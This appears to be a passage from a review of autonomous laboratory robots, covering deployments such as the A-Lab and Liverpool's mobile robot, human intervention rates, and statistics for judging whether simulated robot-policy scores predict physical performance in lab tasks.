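The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic solids by mixing and baking powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes one arm that serves the powder station and two others that carry samples between stations. Before each series of experiments, people load the powders, vials, grinding balls and crucibles.

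This 2023 paper originally had "novel materials" in its title. Its publisher corrected it after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, as Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. The dispute was about what the robots had made, not whether they had mixed and heated the powders, so a long run without mechanical failure does not guarantee a correct scientific result.

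### Recent reports from companies and institutes

By June 2026 the A-Lab had been running for three years. Sisson says it works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This figure measures output and does not show how much help the robots needed.

Chinese laboratories have built similar systems. In *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind*, a single mobile robot served 14 workstations, including machines for dispensing, stirring, drying and centrifuging. A newer two-armed robot at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology opens the centrifuge lid, picks up the tubes, balances them and closes the lid without human intervention, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *Shenzhen's AI robot scientist speeds up key materials research* (2026). The article credits the system with helping to develop several materials but does not give the number of runs or failures, so the robot's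 independence remains unverified.

At the University of Nottingham, two robot arms prepare a liquid mixture, move it to a furnace and retrieve the result. The university's announcement, carried by AZoRobotics as *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026), describes tests of dispensing accuracy and a demonstration of the whole sequence. This is evidence that the sequence works, but doesn't establish that it works reliably in daily use.

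Ginkgo Bioworks also presents its laboratory as autonomous. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026), its co-founder Reshma Shetty says that AI has fundamentally changed how she does science. That may well be true of planning experiments and writing them up, but it doesn't show how reliably the machines handle samples.

### Fixtures in place of dexterity

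The teams with the longest records avoided most of the difficult handling. The table gives some of their substitutes.

| Difficult operation | What the team used instead | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing powder with a spatula | A commercial dosing machine | Liverpool (2020) and the A-Lab |
| Pouring a set amount of liquid | A pump that slows down as a balance nears the target | Liverpool (2020) |
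| Adjusting a pipette's volume | Nine pipettes with preset volumes, used in combination | LabDroid |
| Opening a hood or furnace | A motorized door | Liverpool (2023 and 2024) and the A-Lab |
| Fitting samples to instruments | 3D-printed fingertips, trays and racks | Liverpool (2024) |
| Gripping flasks, plates and caps | Two kinds of gripper | *ReBiA* |
| Starting a machine that has only a button | A false finger attached to the machine | The A-Lab |

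The pump and balance at Liverpool delivered 0.5 to 5 mL to within 0.05 mL, far more accurately than any of the pouring robots described earlier. A laboratory that can choose its equipment can also choose a simpler robot. One group first used a six-jointed arm to assemble tubes and reactors, then switched to a gantry, which moves along straight rails. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* reports that the change extended the robot's reach and helped it route connections more reliably.

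This approach is practical when the set of tasks is narrow. For *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, Mahajan (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people in laboratory automation, many of them heads of companies, and concluded that most procedures can be automated but that automating them often isn't worth the trouble. Someone has to program even a liquid handler for each task, and that work, like writing the scripts in the quantum-dot experiment, is easier to justify if the laboratory repeats the task often.

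None of the teams that documented how they controlled their robots used a simulation-trained policy to handle objects. Darvish and colleagues similarly believe that most, if not all, autonomous experiments in materials science are developed directly in real laboratories. Suzuki and colleagues find that laboratory robots have relied mainly on motions designed in advance. The exceptions they name are the scraping and powder-weighing studies discussed earlier, which tested single skills. The Shenzhen robot may be another exception, since the newspaper mentions "self-learning" algorithms without explaining how or where the robot learned.

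The 2020 Liverpool project used simulation only to check the search algorithm, and did not simulate the robot handling vials. Burger and colleagues used the results of the real experiments to build a model that predicted how much hydrogen a mixture would produce. They then repeated the search 100 times on a computer, and it needed an average of 161 virtual experiments to get within 5% of the best result.

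These deployments therefore provide almost no evidence about how well simulation-trained policies would perform over weeks of laboratory work. They do show that a laboratory can do without such policies if it can keep its vessels, instruments and tasks the same.

### Who repairs the robots at night

An intervention occurs whenever a person must correct, reset or rescue a robot's run. Restocking doesn't count, because people can schedule it during working hours, while interventions tend to come at inconvenient times.

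Sisson writes that when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at the A-Lab after midnight, the work stops, and often the robots can't restart it. A graduate student gets an email and a chat message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. The student can restart a program this way but can't wipe up a spill. If a failure at 1 a.m. has to wait until someone arrives at 9, the laboratory loses eight hours of work.

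The Liverpool team also relied on remote repairs. Eight cameras recorded the stations day and night, and an operator could often judge from the footage whether it was safe to reset a machine and continue. The team also used the footage to log the cause of every error, including those that happened when nobody was there.

In April and May 2019, the system ran for 50 days and processed 3,180 samples. The robot was actively working for about a third of that time, and errors stopped it for 4.5%, or about 54 hours. Dispensing liquid and capping vials caused 60% of the lost time, and the mobile robot caused 17%. The team then improved the positioning and the software, and began checking for faulty supplies such as misshapen vials. By July, the error rate had fallen to about 0.5% of samples.

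At the system's usual pace of 99 samples a day, that is still about one error every two days. An eight-day run of 688 samples would have three or four errors on average, with about a 3% chance of none. The team thought further work could bring the rate down to one or two errors a week.

Burger and colleagues attribute only three of these errors to the robot, in a log of 5,201 samples, and all three were caused by variation in the laser map. If each sample needed seven transfers, as in the eight-day run, the robot failed about once in 12,000 transfers. At the BioAgent robot's average success rate of about 97% per step, the 4,816 transfers in Liverpool would have produced about 144 failures. BioAgent's steps were more varied and often harder, so the comparison does not show which method is better, but it gives an idea of the reliability that a week of unattended work requires.

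The acceptable error rate also depends on the consequences of a failure. Kanda and colleagues point out that procedures that take weeks need especially reliable equipment because they are expensive to repeat. The team published a log of every job the robot ran, with its duration and any errors.

### What the published counts leave out

Logs like these are valuable because a count of completed experiments doesn't show how much human help the robot needed. Suppose two laboratories each report 1,000 robotic experiments, but people rescued the robot five times in one and 200 times in the other. If each rescue took ten minutes, the first laboratory needed less than an hour of help and the second more than 33 hours.

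Counts of experiments also leave out the work of building the system. Suppose one person worked full time for three years on the Liverpool X-ray system, or about 5,100 hours, and that preparing a sample by hand takes 20 minutes. The robots would have to process about 15,300 samples to save that much time. At eight samples every nine hours, this would take almost two years of nonstop operation. The calculation ignores what the team learned and any benefit from better data, but it helps explain why laboratories leave many procedures to people.

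Published cases are also skewed toward successes. A team that gives up after a year of debugging usually has nothing to publish, and companies and universities that announce their own systems have little reason to mention the ones they abandoned. Readers therefore can't tell from published cases what share of installations work.

One well-documented run is enough to show that robots can sustain physical experiments, so selective reporting matters much less for that question. The Liverpool project provides this evidence for eight days and LabDroid for six months. A laboratory that wants to know whether its own installation would do as well needs other figures, such as failures per transfer, rescues per week and the hours people spent on both.

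## How well simulated scores predict physical ones

Someone judging a new robot policy often has only a simulated score. The predictive validity of that score is how well it forecasts performance on hardware. A score can be valid for one purpose but not another. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a robot needs an accurate success rate. An engineer choosing between two policies needs only the correct ranking, so it does no harm if the simulator underestimates both success rates by 20 percentage points. An engineer repairing a policy needs the simulated robot to fail for the same reasons as the real one, and otherwise may spend weeks on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

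### Bias, correlation and rank violation

Suppose researchers run $N$ policies in both settings, and policy $i$ succeeds in a share $S_i$ of simulated attempts and $R_i$ of real ones. The mean bias is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i - R_i)$$

which is the sim-to-real gap $\Delta(\pi)$ averaged over the policies. A positive value means that the simulated scores are too high on average, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

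The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

Here $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the averages. The correlation $r$ is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Correlation does not measure bias, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have $r = 1$.

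Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of correlation. It penalizes a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the scores follow a curve, and it can change a lot through noise when the policies are about equally good. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to use alongside it. For each pair of policies, let $V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j|$ if the simulated scores put them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Then

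$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} V_{ij}$$

In words, take each policy's worst misordering, measured by the real difference in performance, and average over the policies. Zero is a perfect score.

For example, suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real attempts and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulated success rates are badly wrong, with a bias of −27 points, but their correlation with the real rates is still 0.91. The simulator misorders only the second and third policies, which differ by 5 points in reality, so the MMRV is $(0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3$ points, or 0.033.

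### SIMPLER and the value of a matched scene

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of approximate simulated copies of two common robot set-ups, to evaluate policies trained on real recordings. To match the arm's motion, they calibrated the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints against recorded movements. To match the images, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and recoloured the robot and objects. They took masses and friction coefficients from typical values for each material.

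Six policies were tested on one robot at three tasks: picking up a drinks can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The correlation between simulated and physical scores averaged 0.924, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), for which lower is better, averaged 0.056. A simpler test, which measures how well a policy predicts a demonstrator's actions on recordings held back from training, had a correlation of only 0.308 with physical scores and an MMRV of 0.375. Three of the six policies were the same model saved at the beginning, partway through and at the end of its training, and such a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to get.

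Both kinds of matching helped. With less accurate joint settings, the MMRV for the can task rose from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. For the drawer task, matching the background, drawer and robot together cut the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.050, and the average difference between simulated and real success rates from 27 to 14 percentage points. Matching the background and drawer but not the robot raised the MMRV to 0.142, which was worse than matching nothing. Li and colleagues suspect that policies perform poorly when parts of a scene look inconsistent with each other.

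Varying the can's mass and the friction of the fingers and drawer changed success rates by at most 15%, and simulated and real results still agreed well. This is reassuring for dry cans and drawers, where a firm grip leaves a wide margin, but it is weaker evidence for a damp vial that is close to slipping.

SIMPLER also reproduced some causes of failure. Patterned table tops lowered the success rates of two policies by an average of 25 percentage points on the real robot and 24 in simulation, while plain coloured ones lowered them by 4 and 2. In another simulated test, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. A second policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

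### Reconstructed scenes on short tabletop tasks

Newer systems build the simulated scene from a video or panoramic image, which removes much of the manual work. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a real workspace this way and tested three policies in both the simulation and the real workspace, with matched starting positions and calibrated cameras. One task was to put a block in a bowl, and the other was to put a banana and a peach on a plate. For both tasks, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in the physical tests, and the correlations between simulated and physical scores were 0.98 and 0.99.

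The simulated success rates, however, were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, except for one policy that did poorly at the fruit task in both settings. Simulated scores are usually expected to be too high. These policies were trained on real demonstrations, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, and the rendered images probably differed a little from their training images. The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on where a policy was trained, and a correction derived from one kind of policy may be wrong for another.

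The evidence is also weaker than the correlations suggest. Each policy had 15 trials per task, so a difference of 7 to 14 percentage points amounts to one or two trials. A random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) was broader, with seven tasks, five policies, and both one-armed and two-armed robots. The average correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. When the team scored each part of a task separately, the average correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95. If most attempts fail at one hard step, the overall success rate hides any differences in the other steps. The team tested policies without task-specific training on the four easier tasks and kept the three harder ones for policies trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, because success rates of zero would have been uninformative.

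In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and physical scores for four policies that set tableware, opened a microwave and folded cloth. They ran 100 simulated and 20 real trials per condition. The correlation pools four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes to new scenes with new objects. Pooling can raise a correlation even if the simulator misorders policies within a level, because most policies do worse at the harder levels in both settings. The team also simulated pouring water but did not include it in the real trials.

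Results are also encouraging for soft materials other than cloth. The plush toy and rope simulations described earlier agreed well with reality. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) replace the physics engine with a network trained on robot recordings to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. They report a strong correlation between simulated scores and real performance. Their recordings include ropes and loose piles, which physics engines simulate poorly. Such a network needs no friction coefficients, but a laboratory would first have to record a robot handling the lab's own materials.

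### What raises or lowers agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators against the same real robot. The researchers ran five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks and changed one thing at a time: the appearance of the scene, the wording of the instruction, the layout, or the objects. For each model, they scored the most damaging change 1 and the least damaging 0. The last four columns show these scores averaged over the five models.

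| Setting | Correlation | MMRV | Appearance | Wording | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | – | – | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

REALM, the simulator with the best correlation, also came closest to the real pattern of failures. VLA-Arena's correlation was nearly as high, but relying on it would have led an engineer to work on handling layout changes when new objects were the bigger problem.

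SIMPLER's correlation was less than half of what its developers had measured with different policies, tasks and robots. A simulator's predictive validity depends on the combination of all three, so a laboratory can't assume that a published correlation will hold for its own setup. Part of the difference may be noise. With five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of change, each real success rate is based on about 45 attempts. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of policies with similar ability.

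A little extra training in the simulator improved agreement, raising REALM's correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halving the MMRV to 0.015, even though some policies became worse at some simulated tasks. The training seems to have worked by making the simulated images and objects familiar, so that the score reflected the policy's skill instead of the effect of unfamiliar rendering. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks.

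### RoboDojo's ten policies

The studies described so far tried to reproduce the real tasks in simulation. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two separate sets of tasks, 42 simulated and 18 real. The simulated tasks test five abilities: coping with changed scenes, precision, long sequences, memory, and following unfamiliar instructions. Most policies had 150 attempts at each. The real tasks are divided equally among three two-armed robots, with ten attempts per task. Three people scored every real attempt without knowing which policy they were watching.

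When the team froze the results in July 2026, the best of the 30 policies tested in simulation had succeeded in 8.8% of attempts (GPT-6 Astra later scored far higher, as described above). The team tested ten of the 30 on hardware, where the best succeeded in 12.8% of attempts. Expert teleoperators succeeded in 76% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, so the tasks were feasible. The experts may have scored lower in simulation partly because they used virtual-reality equipment there, whereas on hardware they moved a second pair of arms that the robot copied.

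The table shows the ten policies tested in both settings. The last column gives each policy's worst misordering, in percentage points.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Worst misordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 12.8% | 0 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.08% | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 2.96% | 4.4% | 2.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.18% | 3.9% | 3.3 |
| X-VLA | 6.52% | 3.3% | 3.9 |
| StarVLA-α | 3.24% | 1.7% | 5.5 |
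| π0 | 1.53% | 1.7% | 5.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.31% | 1.7% | 5.5 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.14% | 0.6% | 0 |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0.0% | 0 |

Scores average 2.8% in simulation and 3.7% on hardware, so the mean bias is only −0.9 points. Some individual policies have larger errors, which partly cancel in the average. For example, simulation overestimates X-VLA's score by 3.2 points and underestimates InternVLA-A1's by 6.1.

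The correlation between simulated and physical scores is 0.63. With only ten policies, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0 to 0.9. Removing π0.5, which came first in both settings, lowers the correlation to 0.32.

The last column adds up to 32 points, so the MMRV is 3.2 points, or 0.032. The simulated scores did not rank the policies well, even though this MMRV is better than the 0.056 that Li and colleagues reported for SIMPLER. They misordered 10 of the 42 pairs whose real success rates differed. InternVLA-A1 came second on hardware and eighth in simulation, so choosing the top five policies in simulation for real trials would have left it out.

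The MMRV is small because all the policies did badly. Their real success rates lie between 0% and 12.8%, so no misordering can count for more than 12.8 points. Even a simulator that ranked the ten policies in reverse order would have an MMRV of 0.105, which is better than SIMPLER's 0.128 in the three-simulator comparison. If every real success rate were seven times as high and the simulated scores stayed the same, the MMRV would rise to 0.22 and the correlation would still be 0.63. It would help if researchers reported the worst possible MMRV for their policies next to the measured one, which here is about 30% of the worst.

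A low correlation could come from the tasks, the training data or the simulator, so these results don't show that RoboDojo's physics is poor. Chen and colleagues did not design the simulated and real tasks as matched pairs. They also trained each of the ten types of model in the table separately for the two sets, using simulated demonstrations for the simulated tasks and real demonstrations for the real ones.

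The real results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. In 1,800 real attempts, the ten policies succeeded 67 times, and 33 of those successes came from one task, stacking bowls. Stacking bowls and standing up bottles accounted for 11 of InternVLA-A1's 13 successes, so it might not have come second with a different set of 18 tasks. In the real task closest to laboratory work, inserting tubes, the ten policies together succeeded twice in 100 attempts.

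Even within the simulator, the ranking depended on the conditions. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the overall leader, scored 22.0 out of 100 on one group of tasks in familiar scenes, but 1.6 when the team varied the lighting, background, clutter and objects. Another policy, Spatial Forcing, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. These scores include credit for partly completed tasks.

The benchmark gives repeatable results both in simulation and on hardware. When the team repeated evaluations of three policies, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 0.5 points across graphics cards in simulation and 1.3 points across rounds on hardware. Repeatable simulated scores can still be poor predictors of physical ones.

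Some real failures also had little effect on the simulated scores. DM0 often sent unsteady commands that made the real arms move erratically, and people had to watch it closely or step in. In simulation, the same behaviour only lowers the score. A laboratory would want to know about this behaviour before running such a policy near glassware.

### What small trials can establish

Real trials are the standard against which researchers judge a simulator, but small ones establish little. Suppose a robot racks 9 of 10 tubes. An exact 95% interval for its true success rate $p$ runs from the rate at which nine or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which nine or fewer would:

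$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.555, \qquad 1 - p^{10} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.997$$

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 56% to 99.7%. At the lower end, the robot fails with nearly every second tube, and at the upper end with about one in 400. (The Wilson interval, a common approximation, is slightly narrower. It gives the 60% to 98% quoted earlier for the robot that scooped powder in nine of ten trials.)

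The 95% confidence interval for a robot's success rate narrows slowly as attempts accumulate. After 90 successes in 100 attempts, it still runs from about 82% to 95%. Researchers need about 200 attempts with each of two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 80%. That is practical for short tasks, since Chen and colleagues completed 180 real attempts in under three and a half hours. High reliability takes longer to show. A robot has to complete 299 attempts without a failure before researchers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$.

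Simulated attempts are easy to run in large numbers, but more of them only make the estimate of the simulated success rate more precise. If the simulator overestimates real success by 10 points, it will still do so after a million runs. A small number of paired trials can estimate this bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 10,000 simulated runs. An engineer then runs 50 real attempts and simulates each from the same starting position. The simulated robot succeeds in 44 and the real one in 39, and the five extra simulated successes are the only disagreements. The bias is about 10 points, so the best estimate of the real success rate is 75%. Its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 6 for the 50 real attempts alone. The gain in precision depends on how often the paired outcomes agree, and it disappears if the simulator often mispredicts individual attempts.

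### Tasks and policies that the studies leave out

The high correlations come mostly from short tasks on a tabletop, in scenes that researchers had matched to the real ones. SIMPLER's tasks involve largely rigid objects and fixed cameras. Sato and colleagues assume that nothing in the workspace moves except the robot and the objects it handles. Ranawaka and colleagues limit their system to tabletop layouts. The main soft objects tested were cloth, rope and a plush toy. None of these studies compared simulated and real volumes of poured liquid, tested wet glassware, or followed a procedure that lasted hours. The steps of a long procedure depend on one another, so a simulator that predicts single steps well may still mispredict the whole procedure.

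A correlation can also weaken once developers start using the simulator to improve their policies. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on robot navigation in which policies trained in simulation may have exploited the simulator's imperfections. The policies that Li and colleagues tested could not have done this, because they had learned from real recordings. Chen and colleagues also check submitted policies on hidden layouts to discourage tuning to the published scenes. The hidden layouts use the same physics engine, however, so this check does not detect a policy that exploits a flaw in the engine. Only further real trials can do that, and developers would have to repeat them as their policies change.

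Testing whether simulated scores predict physical ones for glassware would require running several policies of clearly different ability on the same vessels in simulation and on a physical robot. At least some of the policies would have to succeed fairly often. Otherwise, as in RoboDojo's comparison, every policy would score too close to zero for the ranking to mean much.

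## What success in a simulated laboratory is evidence for

In a simulated laboratory, some events are computed from physics and others are triggered by programmed rules. A beaker slides off a table because the physics engine computed its motion, but liquid may move from one vessel to another only because the robot's pouring movement met a programmed criterion. Such rules make it practical to simulate a whole experiment, but they let a robot complete a step without getting the physical part right.

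### Computed and declared events

Darvish and colleagues built their simulator, MATTERIX, from two programs. A physics engine moves solid objects and treats liquids and powders as particles, and a "semantics engine" handles what the physics engine leaves out. When a simulated liquid handler pushes its pipette into a disposable tip, the semantics engine attaches the tip. It also calculates temperatures from the heat that flows between objects, and reaction speeds from the standard equation

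$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/RT}$$

where $k$ is the rate constant, $T$ the temperature and $R$ the gas constant. Chemists supply rough values for $A$ and $E_a$. In a comparison with a real two-step colour change, the first step ran faster in simulation than in the beaker. Darvish and colleagues treat these results as a check that a workflow makes chemical sense, not as quantitative predictions.

*Pipette* scores its 12 biomedical tasks mainly by positions and times. A robot passes the test-tube task if it lifts the tube 2 cm and holds it for half a second without tilting it too far. It passes another task by bringing a pipette within 12 cm of a Petri dish, measured horizontally, although a standard dish is only about 9 cm across. When the gripper enters an invisible zone around the centrifuge's button, the program raises the lid over two seconds. The developers also made the simulated gripper very stiff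 so that objects would slip less. No task requires the robot to transfer liquid.

*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model for laboratory work whose training includes pouring. In the simulated environment, RoboGenesis, the liquid in a vessel is a coloured shape. When a pouring step succeeds, the program moves the shape to the other vessel.

*Labimus* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes more of the outcome. Its simulated powder consists of small rigid grains, and the balance displays the total mass of the grains that have landed on its pan. A simulated humanoid has to weigh out 0.850 g to within 0.001 g. The team has not yet tested policies on scooping and weighing, but it has tested one on placing a weighing boat on the pan. That policy succeeded in 8 of 150 trials, and the boat was within 15 mm of the centre in only 5 of those. The paper also describes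 AutoBio, a set of 16 simulated biology tasks with special models for screw threads and for liquids that stay nearly still.

Training in a simulated laboratory doesn't help every policy, even when the policy is tested in the same simulator. *Pipette* compares three policies trained on 30 human demonstrations per task, with and without simulated replays of those demonstrations. With the replays, the small model SmolVLA closed the centrifuge lid in 83% of trials, up from 6%. But π0 stayed below 20% on all four placement tasks, and ACT's success rate at placing a tube on a balance fell from 58% to 3%. Placing a tube is less forgiving than closing a lid, because a hinged lid can only move one way, while a free-standing tube tips over if the gripper touches it at a slightly wrong angle.

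### What the physical checks measured

Darvish and colleagues had a real arm pour water into a beaker that it located by camera, and it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. It poured 59.6 mL on average, compared with 61.3 mL in simulation, but the real amounts varied more, with a spread of 7.9 mL compared with 4.4 mL. If these spreads are standard deviations and the amounts follow a normal distribution, about 72% of simulated pours and 47% of real ones would fall within 5 mL of a 60 mL target. The arm followed a programmed sequence of movements, so the test provides little evidence about learned policies.

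Ren and colleagues tested their model on a real arm with four tasks: shaking a liquid, pouring a liquid, operating a magnetic stirrer, and inserting and removing a funnel. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and ran 50 trials under each condition. Pouring succeeded in 86% of trials on a clear bench with the target in a familiar area, and in 72% with clutter and unfamiliar positions. They do not report the volumes poured.

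The LabVLA paper concludes that training in simulation transfers to hardware. The evidence for this is thin, because π0.5, a general model not trained on the paper's laboratory simulations, did nearly as well on the real arm. LabVLA beat π0.5 by 19 percentage points on six simulated laboratory tasks but by only 1.5 to 3.5 points on the real arm. The simulated and real tasks were different, so the difference between these leads doesn't measure the simulator's accuracy. The results do show that a model can have a large lead in a simulated laboratory and almost none on a real bench.

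The developers of *Pipette* and *Labimus* have not yet run physical tests.

### From simulated success to physical ability

Someone who infers a physical ability from a simulated success relies on four premises:

1. The simulator models whatever decides whether the task succeeds.
2. Its scores track physical ones for this kind of task.
3. They also do so for the particular task in question, which nobody has tested physically.
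4. The physical robot will have the same time, retries and human help.

A simulator that merely declares a step to have happened gives that step a success rate of 100%. Let $P(C)$ be the chance that the robot gets through the computed steps, and $P(D \mid C)$ the chance that the declared steps then go right physically. The real success rate is

$$P_{\text{real}} = P(C) \times P(D \mid C)$$

If an arm completes 90% of pours in simulation, but 15% of those would spill in reality, the real success rate is about 77%. Every simulator leaves things out, and many omissions do no harm. They are harmless for tip loading, because real liquid handlers pick up tips dependably, but they matter for pouring into a narrow neck, where the flow of the liquid is the hard part.

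Little is yet known about whether simulated scores track physical ones in a laboratory. The high correlations in the previous section came from household objects in carefully matched scenes. In *LabDex*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few laboratory comparisons. They tested π0.5 on an arm with a five-fingered hand, with 50 trials per task in each setting. The ranges cover beakers of different sizes or positions.

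| Task | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a round-bottom flask | 12% | 56% |
| Picking up a graduated cylinder | 4% | 26% |
| Picking up a beaker | 82–100% | 64% |
| Putting a held beaker on a balance | 90–94% | 2% |
| Pouring from a held cylinder into a flask | 78% | 72% |
| Putting the cylinder back on the table | 92% | 92% |

The simulator overestimated real-world success with round flasks and greatly underestimated it with the balance. However, the policies learned from 200 demonstrations per task on the real robot and only 50 in simulation, so the simulator may not have caused these differences. The 2% success rate on the simulated balance also looks like a quirk of that test, because a policy that picked up the beaker first then placed it on the simulated balance in 54% of trials. These results neither prove nor refute the premise.

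Extending a result to an untested task is risky even on hardware. The real robot picked up a 200 mL beaker in every trial when the beaker stood alone, in 42% of trials with a graduated cylinder nearby, and in none with a 100 mL beaker nearby. A policy trained on six grasping tasks picked up an unfamiliar 100 mL beaker in 96% of trials, but a reagent bottle in 20% and a three-necked flask in none. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026) notes that developers of laboratory simulators mostly specify tasks by hand instead of deriving them from written protocols. This probably favours tasks that are easy to simulate, which may add to the risk.

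Nobody can test every task physically, so some extrapolation is unavoidable. The beaker result suggests that extrapolation can work when the new task resembles the old one in the features that determine success, such as the shape the fingers have to hold. A shared description, such as "picking up glassware", is not enough.

A task can be easier or harder in simulation than in a real laboratory. Many simulators pause while a language model computes, and all of them can restore a clean, fully stocked bench after a failure. But *Pipette* ends the test-tube task after 7 seconds, while a real laboratory could easily allow a minute. A laboratory can reproduce some of the simulator's advantages. Capped vials can sit while a slow model computes, and a technician can reset the bench. With a technician involved, the result is for the robot and technician together, so the assessor should count how often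 the technician had to help.

Doubts about the premises add up. An assessor who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give only a 41% chance that all four are true. If a premise is false, the robot may still be able to do the task, but its success in simulation is a poor reason to think so.

### When the simulated arm fails

How far a result should change an assessor's mind depends on how strict the simulator is. By Bayes' rule,

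$$\frac{P(\text{able} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unable} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{able})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unable})}$$

Here "able" means that the system could do the task physically. The table shows two invented simulators and an assessor who starts at 50%.

| Simulator | Able systems that pass | Unable systems that pass | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
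|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Harsh | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Failure in a simulator that is harder than the real laboratory is weak evidence that a robot can't do the task. Simulated laboratories can be harder by accident. In one of Darvish and colleagues' trials, the simulated table was smaller than the real one and a beaker fell off it, but the real pour succeeded.

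The more important reason for caution is that a language model may not need a robot arm to do the experiments. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng et al., 2026) had models carry out 35 simulated science experiments by operating a robot arm and reading instruments through cameras. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a success rate of 41.4%. For five of the experiments, including a titration, the team then replaced the arm with software commands that carried out every operation without fail.

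| What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the experiment, move the arm and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Move the arm and read the instruments, with a written method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan the experiment and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Giving the models the written method made no difference while they still had to move the arm. When Gao and colleagues supplied the instrument readings as text, the three models calculated the right answer in 96% to 100% of 27 experiments. DeepSeek's model mainly lacks a way to handle the equipment, but an assessor who saw only the first row would conclude that it can't run a titration.

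Real laboratories can supply that handling with the fixtures and liquid handlers described earlier, by sending a written order to a contract laboratory, or by having a person follow instructions at the bench. None of these is as reliable as a command that never fails, and each changes what a success is evidence for. For example, a person who notices a loose stopper and tightens it has contributed to the result, and so has a contract laboratory that queries a mistake in the order.

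If other people or machines do the handling, the assessor needs evidence about the model's experimental decisions. Some simulated laboratories test only these decisions. In *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), a model describes the experiments it wants in ordinary language, and a second AI agent returns readings from a real laboratory's records or from programs fitted to them. When the researchers hid some recorded readings on three tasks, the fitted programs predicted them with a median error of 2.47%. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 45.0 out of 100, so choosing the right experiments remains difficult even without physical handling. A high score would be good evidence that a model can plan experiments, but it would provide no evidence about physical handling.

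### A plate-transfer workflow

Suppose a system succeeds at a simulated workflow in which an arm moves a plate of dyed water from a shelf to a liquid handler, then to a shaker, then to a plate reader, and back to the shelf. The plate is rigid and its size is known, and dependable machines measure and mix the liquid. The simulator computes most of what matters, and the steps it marks as done without simulating them are mostly ones that rarely fail.

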